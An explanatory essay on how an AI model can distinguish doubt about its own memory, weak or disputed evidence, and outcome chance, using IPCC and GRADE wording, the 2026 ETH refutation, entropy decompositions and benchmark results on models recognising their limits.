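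Under the note's instructions, the authors should withhold a confidence level when evidence and agreement are both low, but 88% assigned one. The 12% share who declined was the same as for low evidence with high agreement, and close to the 14% for robust evidence with low agreement. One author refused to combine the ratings, writing that "I do not believe they can be squashed into a single confidence statement".

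Kause and colleagues also asked what range of probabilities the authors had in mind for "likely" and "very unlikely" when each came with a confidence level. They then counted how many of the answers stayed within the range in the note:

| Wording | Range in the note | Answers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
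| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The scoring was strict, since an answer of 60–90% for "likely" would count as outside the range, but the confidence level still had a clear effect. When "medium" replaced "high", the authors moved both ends of their ranges towards 50% and widened the ranges. They let doubt about the evidence change the probability, although the note treats the two separately.

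This is reasonable enough. The overall probability in the migraine example does the same, because doubt about the trials pulls the patient's chance of responding below 50%. But if a writer has already made that adjustment, a reader who makes it again counts the same doubt twice. Interviews by Janzwood, cited by Kause and colleagues, found that some authors treat the two scales as interchangeable, while others treat confidence as a judgement about how good the likelihood estimate is. If report writers disagree on this, an assistant can't assume that "likely" always means the same thing in their reports.

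### How medicine grades its evidence

Medical researchers mostly rate evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers use the rating to show how sure they are that the true effect of a treatment is close to their estimate. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence on one drug could be rated high for migraine days and low for a rare side effect.

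Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens to people, usually starts at low. Reviewers then take off one or more levels if they find a serious problem of any of these types:

- Risk of bias, for example if patients knew whether they were taking the drug or a placebo.
- Inconsistency, if one trial finds a large benefit and another finds none, with no good explanation.
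- Indirectness, if the trials enrolled only people under 40 and the person asking is 65.
- Imprecision, if the trials were so small that the result is compatible with both a large benefit and none.
- Publication bias, if companies seem to have published the favourable trials and kept the others back.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, most often because the effect is very large.

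GRADE has no rating for expert agreement. Its "inconsistency" criterion covers differences between study results, so neurologists could disagree strongly about a drug even if the evidence on it is rated high. An assistant that used only GRADE would need another source for what specialists think.

The GRADE Working Group also recommends standard phrases, so that readers can recognise the rating from the sentence. For a drug that reduces migraine days, they would be roughly:

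| Rating | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces migraine days |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces migraine days |
| Low | The drug may reduce migraine days |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on migraine days |

The hedge depends only on the quality of the evidence. Other words, such as "slightly" or "a large reduction", describe the size of the benefit.

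### "Probably" in one system and "likely" in the other

"Probably" and "likely" mean the same thing to most people, and GRADE accepts either word to mark moderate evidence. On the IPCC scale, "likely" marks a probability of at least 66%, so the same word can describe either the strength of the evidence or the probability of an outcome.

Suppose the evidence on the migraine drug is moderate and the best estimate is that half of patients respond. A reviewer following GRADE could write, "The drug probably halves migraine days in about half of patients." A patient could easily hear "it will probably work for me", but on the IPCC scale a 50% chance of responding is only "about as likely as not". The two systems come apart in other cases too:

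| Situation | GRADE wording | IPCC wording for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that 50% respond | No hedge | About as likely as not |
| Moderate evidence that 50% respond | "Probably" | About as likely as not |
| Strong evidence that 1 in 1,000 has a side effect | No hedge | Exceptionally unlikely |
| One small, weak study in which 90% responded | "May" | Limited evidence, with no probability |

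In the side-effect row, the GRADE sentence has no hedge ("the drug causes this side effect"), even though almost no patient will experience the side effect. In the last row, a 90% response rate gets the most tentative wording in the table because the 90% figure itself is in doubt.

Cancer researchers use "probably" in another way. The International Agency for Research on Cancer sorts substances and exposures into groups such as "carcinogenic to humans" and "probably carcinogenic to humans". Van der Bles and colleagues note that this "probably" has no number attached and doesn't indicate how large the danger is. Processed meat and cigarettes are both in the "carcinogenic to humans" group because the evidence that they cause cancer is about equally convincing, although cigarettes are far more dangerous.

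An assistant's training text contains all of these usages, usually without the table that defines them. Researchers can test how well models recover the intended grade, but an assistant can avoid part of the problem by stating what it is grading. For example, it can write "The trials are of moderate quality, and about half of the patients in them responded" without using "probably" or "likely".

### Doubt about the quantity and doubt about its basis

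The distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty is a more general way to separate these statements. Van der Bles and colleagues illustrate it with a criminal trial. The probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty. If a forensic expert testifies that the chance of a random DNA match is 1 in 10 million, doubts about the expert's competence, the sample's cleanliness or whether the database was big enough to support that figure are indirect uncertainty.

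A Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research, looked at whether immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy helped cancer patients live longer. It estimated a hazard ratio of 0.94, meaning a 6% lower risk of dying in any given period. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 1.06, so the data were compatible with anything from a 17% reduction in risk to a 6% increase. The reviewers rated this evidence as high quality, so it would be wrong to call it weak merely because it left open whether the treatment helped.

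Direct uncertainty and evidence ratings partly overlap. A wide confidence interval expresses direct uncertainty, but in GRADE it can also lower the evidence rating for imprecision. An assistant that reports the interval and the lower rating as separate problems counts the same doubt twice.

Indirect uncertainty can sometimes become direct. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a method by Turner and colleagues in which experts estimate how far each flaw in a study could have shifted its result. Including those estimates widens the original confidence interval. Combining the 0.8 in the migraine example with the fallback response rate of 30% is a simple version of this method. The method depends on trusting the experts' numbers, which is one reason medical reviewers and the IPCC usually keep a grade in words.

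Ratings of evidence strength and expert agreement have no obvious place for a model's confidence. Cochrane reviewers have the trials in front of them, so readers rarely have to ask whether the reviewers remember the results correctly. Readers do have to ask this about an assistant working from memory, which is like a witness who once read a forensic report. A judge would want to know how well the witness remembers the report, as well as how good the report was.

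### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems disproved a claim that most experts in the field had assumed for years. The claim concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which Xu Yue (2026) describes in *China Science Daily* as a set of switches with a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

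There are cleverer methods than trying every setting, but until 2026 all of them took exponentially long in the hardest cases. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n switches. Other researchers then used ETH to argue that many other problems must also be hard.

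The evidence for such claims was mostly that nobody had managed to refute them. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), another of Gasarch's posts, reproduces notes he wrote about two years earlier on several related beliefs. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists widely believed that no algorithm could solve it much faster than the standard one. Gasarch gave two reasons to agree. Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence", and the belief was also his own opinion. AI systems have since found faster algorithms for that problem too.

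In the IPCC's terms, this was high agreement with limited evidence. Relying on that agreement was defensible. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) argued that too much scepticism can harm science, and that researchers should not discard all evidence short of proof. In *NP is Hard* (2018), on the same blog as Gasarch's posts, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow complained that people who distrusted the consensus picked out a few surprises and ignored the great majority of theorems, which had turned out as expected. Gasarch's example of dividing angles is one of those expected results.

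The agreement was less complete than it looked, however. Fortnow was replying partly to Ryan Williams, who had put the probability that P = NP at 20%. (P = NP would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Fortnow thought 20% was too high by nearly 20 percentage points. Both expected P and NP to be different, so they would have voted the same way in a poll. But P = NP would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and so make ETH false, which means that anyone who put 20% on P = NP had to put at least 20% on ETH being false. In lecture slides titled *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Williams described his disbelief in a stronger version of ETH as a minority view.

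In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow acknowledged that nobody could be completely confident in strong assumptions like the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. An assistant answering a question about ETH in September 2026 should likewise have said that most complexity theorists assume it is true, that nobody has proved it, and that the main support for it is that attempts to refute it have failed.

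### What a model with the proof should have said

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted ETH. Fortnow described the result two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a smaller factor, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent falls below cn, whatever positive value c has. This is what ETH ruled out. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic released its own paper.

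Suppose a model had found this proof before anyone else knew of it. How confident it should have been depends on whether the computer had checked the proof yet. Take some invented numbers. The model starts from expert opinion and puts 5% on ETH being false. It then writes a long proof and finds no mistake in it. If it would produce such a convincing argument ten times as often when ETH is false as when ETH is true, the odds that ETH is false become

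(0.05 / 0.95) × 10 = 0.53,

which is a probability of 0.34. A long argument against a settled opinion is still more likely to contain a hidden mistake than to be right, and the model should say so. If it had started from 20% instead, the probability would be 0.71. At this stage, what experts think makes a large difference.

Now the proof passes the computer check. If a faulty proof would pass only once in a million times and a sound one would always pass, this result multiplies the odds by a million and raises the probability to 0.999998. Starting from 20% gives almost the same answer. A model in this position should say that ETH is false. "ETH may be false" would be misleading because it expresses doubt that the model has no reason to have.

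The result would still be in doubt if the computer had checked a different statement from the one the model claimed. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

The model would also have had to describe expert opinion correctly. Before the announcement, most complexity theorists assumed that ETH was true, even though the model had a proof that it was false. An accurate answer would have been: "ETH is false. I have a proof, and a computer has checked it. Most experts still assume that ETH is true, but they have not seen the proof." Saying that experts disagree about ETH would have exaggerated the dispute, and saying that they now accept that it is false would have been untrue.

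Expert opinion then changed quickly. Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was "safe to assume" ETH was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. For a while, though, experts could accept the result without being able to explain it. According to Xu, Impagliazzo called the first version that OpenAI sent completely unreadable, and he, Paturi and Williams helped prepare a clearer one before publication. They planned to write a fully readable proof and hold review meetings, the last of them in 2027. An assistant whose training ended before October 2026 might still report the old consensus, so a statement about expert agreement needs a date.

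High confidence that ETH is false does not extend to every related claim. Many results had the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Fortnow stresses that those problems are not easy just because ETH is false, and that the new algorithm gives nothing new for some famous ones, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The algorithm also won't speed up any real computer. Szeider calculated that its best version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store.

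Experts believed ETH mainly because nobody had found a faster algorithm. The checked proof supplied one, which is why it can outweigh their opinion so completely. An assistant that disagrees with neurologists about the migraine drug is in a much weaker position. It has probably learned about the same trials they have read, it may remember them wrongly, and no computer can check its conclusion. Unless it can point to a trial or an error they have missed, their agreement should count heavily against its view.

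## Chance in the outcome itself

Even if the assistant remembers the migraine trials correctly, the trials are right, and every neurologist accepts them, the patient still doesn't know whether the drug will work for them. This remaining uncertainty is outcome chance. The idea is harder to apply to a patient than to a coin, because the chance that the drug will work depends on what information is available and which other patients the doctor compares them with. Some researchers doubt that anyone can cleanly separate chance from missing knowledge, especially in a language model.

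### A coin before and after the toss

A fair coin that nobody has tossed yet is the standard example of chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* points out that no extra context or training data would let a language model predict heads with more than 50% success. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is fixed, and any remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing it. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes peeking at the coin before covering it. He then has no uncertainty about the result, while the other person can still only say "50–50". The probability depends on what a person knows, so two people can correctly give different probabilities for the same coin.

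People can also lack relevant knowledge before the toss. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show audiences that their initial "50–50" depended on trust. In the University of Dundee's *Example: coin toss*, the randomness of the toss is aleatory, but it is an epistemic question whether the coin has two different sides and whether the person tossing it can favour one of them. Checking the coin removes the first doubt, and watching earlier tosses reduces the second, but the randomness of the toss remains.

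Confusing the two can lead to bad predictions. In a blog post, John D. Cook discusses the common claim that a coin that has just landed heads 20 times in a row still has a 50% chance of landing tails next. That is true if the coin is fair, but 20 heads in a row are a good reason to doubt that it is. Suppose one coin in 1,000 has two heads. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, while a two-headed coin does so every time. After 20 heads, the odds that the coin has two heads therefore rise from 1:999 to about 1,050:1, and the probability of another head is over 99.9%.

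A fair coin toss is unpredictable only to someone with limited information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that a person who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. People who call a toss irreducibly uncertain assume they can inspect the coin but not measure its speed and spin in mid-air.

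This dependence on information is central to *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), an influential paper on engineering risk. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building a model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. They find this distinction useful because it shows where further work could help. Baker cites their paper in the glossary entry *Aleatoric uncertainty*, but makes a much stronger claim by attributing this uncertainty to "unknowable or inherently random factors". An assistant can use the medical literature to support the claim that no available test can predict who will respond, but not the claim that nobody could ever predict it.

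### One patient and the group they are compared with

If half of the patients in a trial respond to a drug, every patient might have an even chance of responding each time they take it, or the drug might always work for half of them and never for the rest. A trial that treats each patient once gives a response rate of 50% in both cases. In the second case, each patient's result is fixed before the first dose, like a coin that has landed under someone's hand, but nobody knows how to predict it. Researchers could investigate which explanation is right by giving the same patients the drug in several separate periods and checking whether the same people responded each time.

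The truth is often in between, with chances varying from patient to patient. Spiegelhalter's example is a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in more than 6,000 people in hospital with Covid-19. The standard analysis assumes that everyone in a treatment group had the same chance of surviving for 28 days, which is certainly false. The benefit was large enough that this assumption hardly affected the conclusion, but the group's survival rate was not any particular patient's chance of surviving.

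Suppose the migraine drug's true response rate is 50%, and half of patients carry a genetic variant. Among carriers, 80% respond, compared with 20% of other patients. An untested patient has a 50% chance of responding, and a genetic test would change this to 80% or 20% without changing the drug or the patient. If nobody had discovered the variant, doctors would regard all the uncertainty as chance.

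Alan Turing, in a definition Spiegelhalter quotes, took the probability of an event to be the share of cases in which someone with particular evidence should expect it. Anyone using this definition has to decide which evidence to use and which cases to count. A 65-year-old woman who has had migraines since childhood could be counted among all adults, women, or people over 60, and each group may have a different response rate. Narrower groups resemble her more closely but contain fewer patients. If only ten trial patients match her, and four of them responded, the 95% confidence interval for the response rate in that group runs from about 12% to 74%. Choosing a narrower group can therefore reduce the role of chance but increase doubt about the evidence.

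The assistant can avoid some of this difficulty by naming the group. "About half of the adults in the trials responded" is more accurate than "you have a 50% chance".

A theorem by the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti explains why it can still be reasonable to apply a group's rate to one person. Suppose a doctor's probability for any sequence of responses stays the same however the patients are ordered. De Finetti proved that the doctor should then act as if each patient had the same unknown chance of responding, independently of the others, and should have degrees of belief about what that chance is. The migraine example, with its rates of 50% and 30%, works this way, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that each patient has a physical chance of responding. This reasoning stops applying when the doctor learns something that sets this patient apart, such as the genetic test result.

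### Splitting the uncertainty into bits

Entropy can measure uncertainty about an outcome in the same way that it measures the spread of a model's answers. For an outcome with probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

If Y is the outcome and F is a set of facts that someone could learn, the standard way to split the entropy is

H(Y) = E[H(Y | F)] + I(Y; F).

H(Y) is the total entropy of the outcome. E[H(Y | F)] is the expected entropy given the facts, which is the average of the outcome's entropy under each possible version of the facts, weighted by the probability of that version. I(Y; F) is the information the facts carry about the outcome, measured by how much the entropy would fall, on average, if someone learned them.

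Machine-learning researchers usually take F to be the correct values of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) present this version in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* and call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic. But the formula works for any facts. In the migraine example, F is whether the assistant's memory is right and whether the trials are right.

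The patient's overall probability of responding is 0.444, so the total is H(0.444) = 0.991 bits.

If the true response rate is 50%, the patient faces 1 bit of uncertainty. If it is 30%, they face H(0.3) = 0.881 bits. Those rates have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28, so the expected entropy given the facts is

0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.881 = 0.967 bits.

This is the part due to chance. The remaining 0.991 − 0.967 = 0.024 bits come from missing knowledge.

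To divide the 0.024 bits between the assistant and the trials, imagine that somebody checks the assistant's memory first. With probability 0.9 the memory is right, the patient's chance becomes 0.46, and the entropy is 0.995 bits. With probability 0.1 it is wrong, the chance becomes 0.30, and the entropy is 0.881 bits. The average is

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.881 = 0.984 bits.

Checking the model's memory therefore removes 0.991 − 0.984 = 0.007 bits of uncertainty on average, which is the part that comes from doubt about its recall. The other 0.017 bits come from doubt about the trials.

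Checking the assistant's memory lowers the entropy only on average. If the check confirms the memory, the entropy rises slightly, from 0.991 to 0.995 bits, because the patient's chance moves closer to 50%. The division also depends on the order of the checks. If a new trial established the true response rate first, it would remove all 0.024 bits, and checking the assistant's memory afterwards would not change the prediction.

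The assistant half-remembers which cranial nerve the trigeminal is and gives "the fifth" a probability of 0.444, so its uncertainty about whether that answer is right is again 0.991 bits. Here, though, all of it is model doubt, because checking a textbook would reduce it to 0.

| Case | Probability | Total bits | Chance | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin before the toss | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
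| The same coin, tossed and covered | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient's response to the drug | 0.444 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.024 |
| "The trigeminal is the fifth nerve" | 0.444 | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |

### Why 0.024 bits can matter

The missing knowledge is whether 500 or 300 of every 1,000 patients will respond to the drug. It accounts for only about 2.4% of the patient's uncertainty, but it could change the patient's decision. A patient might accept the drug's side effects for a 50% chance of relief but not for a 30% chance.

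The share is small because entropy changes slowly near 50%. A patient with a 30% chance of a good outcome has much worse prospects than one with a 50% chance, but their outcome is nearly as uncertain (0.881 bits against 1). Entropy measures how unpredictable the result is, not how good it is.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision and on how bad each kind of mistake is. For example, if the penalty for a bad prediction is the squared error, the matching measure is the variance. The migraine patient's variance is 0.247, of which 0.239 is chance and 0.008 is missing knowledge. Missing knowledge is still only about 3% of the total, so switching to variance doesn't make its share much larger.

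The share looks small partly because it describes only one patient. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that engineers may miss this if they treat that uncertainty as chance. If a clinic gave the drug to 1,000 patients and the response rate were known to be exactly 44.4%, the number of responders would almost always be between about 410 and 480. In the migraine example the expected number is also 444, but the clinic would get roughly 500 responders with a probability of 0.72 or roughly 300 with a probability of 0.28, and almost never a number near 444. This is because all the patients share the same true rate, so an error in the estimated rate affects all of them in the same direction.

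Engineers face the same problem when they calculate the chance that a structure will fail. The usual formula assumes perfect knowledge of how loads and strengths vary. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider such knowledge almost impossible to obtain in practice. The estimated chance of failure therefore also reflects gaps in what the engineers know.

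### Being certain that a chance is 50%

A model can be very confident that a patient has a 50% chance of responding to a treatment, because "half of patients respond" and "this patient will respond" are different claims. If the model has just read large, careful trials that established the rate, it can assign a probability of 0.99 to the first claim and 0.5 to the second. Similarly, a person who has inspected a coin can be sure that it is fair without knowing how it will land.

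Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions and confidence as the model's belief that a prediction is correct. Before a fair coin toss, the spread between heads and tails is as wide as possible, but the model's confidence in the statement "the chance of heads is 50%" can be close to 1.

This confident 50% differs from a 50% that comes from ignorance in how it responds to new evidence. Someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely, will also give heads a probability of 50%. After seeing a single toss, they will move to 0% or 100%, whereas the person who knows the coin is fair will stay at 50%.

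The probabilities that a language model assigns to its words may not show whether an outcome is random or the model just doesn't know it. A model that puts 0.5 on "heads" and 0.5 on "tails" could be describing a fair coin or guessing about a coin that has already landed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states more generally that token probabilities cannot by themselves separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An assistant that knows which kind applies can make this clear in its wording. "The chance is 50%" suits a well-established rate, while "I think it may be around 50%" would wrongly suggest that the rate is in doubt.

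### One word for several things

Researchers use the word "aleatoric" for different things, some of which are not chance. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) gives not knowing whether a die is loaded as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Anyone could investigate that by rolling the die repeatedly, and the Dundee example classes the same kind of doubt about a coin as epistemic.

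Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, define aleatoric uncertainty as variability that further training could not remove, but they use the term for the spread of a model's next-word probabilities while it solves school mathematics problems. Those problems have one right answer, and a better-trained model would often be surer of it. The measure therefore doesn't isolate irreducible uncertainty, though it is useful for predicting which solutions will be wrong.

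Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use "aleatoric" even more loosely in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a model to state its confidence in its answers to factual questions. They called a wrong answer "epistemic" if the model's confidence was above 0.5 and "aleatoric" otherwise. A second language model classified the errors by reading the reasoning and ignoring the stated number. Training raised the "aleatoric" share of errors from 7.6% to 65.1%.

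Training taught the model to voice doubt when it was wrong, which is an improvement. It did not turn missing knowledge into chance, as the researchers' definition would imply if taken literally. The facts were as easy to look up as before, and the researchers themselves used the model's doubt as a signal to retrieve more information. By their definition, an assistant that wrongly answered "the sixth" to the question about the trigeminal nerve would make an epistemic error if it sounded sure and an aleatoric one if it sounded hesitant.

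Others use "aleatoric" for ambiguity in the question. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't name the sport. They suggest that a model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. But uncertainty that a clarifying question can remove isn't irreducible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had already made this objection to an earlier paper that used the term the same way. An ambiguous question is better treated as a gap in the assistant's knowledge of what the person means.

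### Whether two kinds are enough

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the confusion comes from conflicting definitions as well as careless wording. They list seven schools of thought and show that these disagree even about the coin with either two heads or two tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if the term means how much the remaining possibilities differ, but close to zero if it means how many remain, because only two are left. A third school defines it as a question's distance from the training data, which can't be measured without knowing what the data were.

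The definition of aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Researchers who take the straight line as given call this error aleatoric, while those willing to try a curve call it epistemic.

Conversation makes the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty even less stable. Suppose a patient asks whether "the new migraine drug" will work, without saying which drug. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because the assistant cannot resolve it from those words alone, but it also looks epistemic because the assistant can ask a follow-up question. Kirchhof and colleagues, following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, describe an uncertainty that counts as epistemic until the assistant stops asking questions, then as aleatoric, and then as epistemic again if the assistant thinks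 of another question.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way division "too crude" for language models because it does not show which stage of the process produced the uncertainty. They propose four sources: the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and decoding, the step that picks tokens using those probabilities. This list could help a developer find out why a model's answers vary, but the migraine patient's response to the drug doesn't depend on any of the four. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) also counts decoding as a possible source of aleatoric uncertainty. A developer can remove that randomness by always taking the most likely token, but this doesn't change the fact that the drug works for only some patients.

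*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One defines it as the information term in the entropy formula, and the other as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In a medical version of Young's example, a drug works either for everyone over 65 or for nobody over 65, with equal probability, and every trial enrols only people under 40, whose results are unrelated to whether it works in the older group. A 66-year-old's outcome is then uncertain by 1 bit. Under the formula, all of that uncertainty is epistemic, because anyone who knew whether the drug works in people over 65 could predict the outcome. But no number of further trials in people under 40 would reduce it, while treating one person over 65 would remove it.

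Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: chance, doubt that more of the same data would reduce, and doubt that only a different kind of data would reduce. Separating the last two is useful for medical questions, because an assistant that recognises only one type of missing knowledge could recommend the wrong research, such as a larger trial when a trial in older people is needed.

Defenders of the two-way division can reply that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some kind of data. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction if any data counts, but points out that practical methods usually assume more data of the same kind. A better defence is to specify what counts as obtainable, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do by defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments could reduce. The boundary then moves when a new test or trial becomes possible,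 as it should, but it is clear at any given time.

Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the two terms are still useful, especially for choosing which data to collect during training. They want people who use the terms to define them and say what the estimates are for. By 2024, researchers were posting about one paper a day with either term in its title or abstract.

Bickford Smith and colleagues think two words cannot cover all the quantities researchers care about. They also warn that when a model has learned from limited data, the terms in the entropy formula only estimate how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data, and these estimates can be very inaccurate. The 0.967 and 0.024 bits in the migraine example are exact because the example supplies every probability. A real assistant would have to estimate those probabilities, and mistakes about the response rate would distort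 its estimate of how much of the uncertainty is chance.

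## Whether models can tell the kinds apart

To explain why it is uncertain, an assistant has to distinguish its own possible mistakes from weak evidence and from chance. Researchers have tested parts of this skill by checking whether models recognise their own limits, guess correctly how confident climate scientists are in a finding, weigh experimental results sensibly and describe known risks in suitable words. Many of the tested models are at least a generation old, so the scores are better evidence of which parts are difficult than of how well the newest models would do.

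### A flawed question or a limited model

When a model can't answer a question, it may lack the knowledge, or the question may have no single answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a set of over 3,500 questions, to test whether models can tell the difference. Some questions have a definite answer that is hard to find without a search engine or strong mathematics. Others leave out necessary information or have no objective answer (for example, what do people born deaf hear when they think?). The researchers gave 18 models only the questions and told them to reason step by step, then either answer, say that the problem was in the question ("data uncertain") or say that they weren't able to answer it ("model uncertain").

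Each model's own performance determined which questions counted as too hard for it. If a model failed an answerable question, the correct label for that model was "model uncertain".

Ren and colleagues gave each model an F1 score for each label. F1 combines recall R, the share of relevant cases that the model catches, with precision P, which measures how often the label is right when the model uses it:

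F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They adjusted precision so that answerable and unanswerable questions counted equally. Suppose a model says "model uncertain" about 30% of the answerable questions it fails and 10% of the unanswerable ones. Then R is 0.30, P is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, and F1 is 0.43, or 43%. Some of the actual scores were:

| Model | Knowledge: question at fault | Knowledge: own limits | Maths: question at fault | Maths: own limits |
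|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 66.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 29.0% | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8% | 48.9% | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8% | 4.0% | 73.1% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 67.9% | 40.5% | 68.1% | 0.0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are fairly good at spotting flawed questions and much worse at admitting their own limits. On the knowledge questions, all 18 models scored lower on recognising their own limits. But several of the scores for spotting flawed questions were near 70%, which is hardly better than the F1 of 67% that a model would get by calling every question flawed (a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5). On the maths questions, six models were better at recognising their own limits than at spotting flawed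 questions.

Long reasoning often made the labels worse. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more of the answerable maths problems than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored zero for recognising its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on hard problems teaches a model to expect a solution, so that it labels the question unanswerable when it can't find one. GPT-5 mini also reasons at length, but it had the highest score for recognising its limits in maths.

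Models made errors in both directions. One problem gave the amount of chocolate one worker made only relative to another's, with no actual amount for either. Models often introduced algebraic symbols and attributed the failure to their own inability to find the values, instead of pointing out that the amounts were missing. Another question was which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a particular leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it often called the question vague.

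Training models to make the distinction helped. Ren and colleagues rewrote maths problems so that some lacked necessary information and others were too hard, then trained two small Qwen models on 5,000 examples. A model earned 1 point for a right answer or the right label, 0 for saying "model uncertain" about an ordinary problem, and −1 for anything else. One model's score for recognising its own limits rose from 23.3% to 53.5% in maths and from 7.6% to 20.7% on knowledge questions, which the training did not include, and its accuracy did not fall. Rewarding a model only for solving problems can apparently make it worse at noticing that a problem has no solution. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model only on answerable problems, its score for spotting flawed maths problems fell from 68.6% to 21.4%, and its score for recognising its own limits on knowledge questions fell to 1.7%.

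UA-Bench has no label for weak evidence, and its "data uncertain" label covers both vague questions and questions nobody could answer. Ren and colleagues also left out questions with more than one source of doubt, which they describe as an open challenge. The migraine question has several sources of doubt, so the right response would need more than one label.

### Comparing a model with other models

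To catch errors that a model repeats every time, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare its answers with those of other models as well as with each other. A program scores how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculate

A = 1 − average similarity between the model's own answers,

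T = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of other models,

E = T − A.

They call A aleatoric uncertainty, E epistemic uncertainty and T the total.

Suppose the migraine assistant always says that 50% of the trial patients responded. Of four other models, one always agrees and three always give other figures. If matching answers score 1 and all others score 0, then A is 0, T is 0.75 and E is 0.75. The assistant never contradicts itself, but the large gap between A and T suggests that it may be wrong.

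Suppose all the models have to guess how a fair coin will land, and each answers "heads" half the time. Two answers match half the time, whether they come from the same model or different ones, so A is 0.5 and E is 0. These figures seem to identify the toss as chance, but they would be exactly the same if every model had only partly learned the number of the trigeminal nerve and answered "fifth" and "sixth" equally often. If the models all gave the best answer, "the chance of heads is 50%", both A and E would be 0. The formula measures how answers vary, which is only loosely connected to whether an outcome depends on chance.

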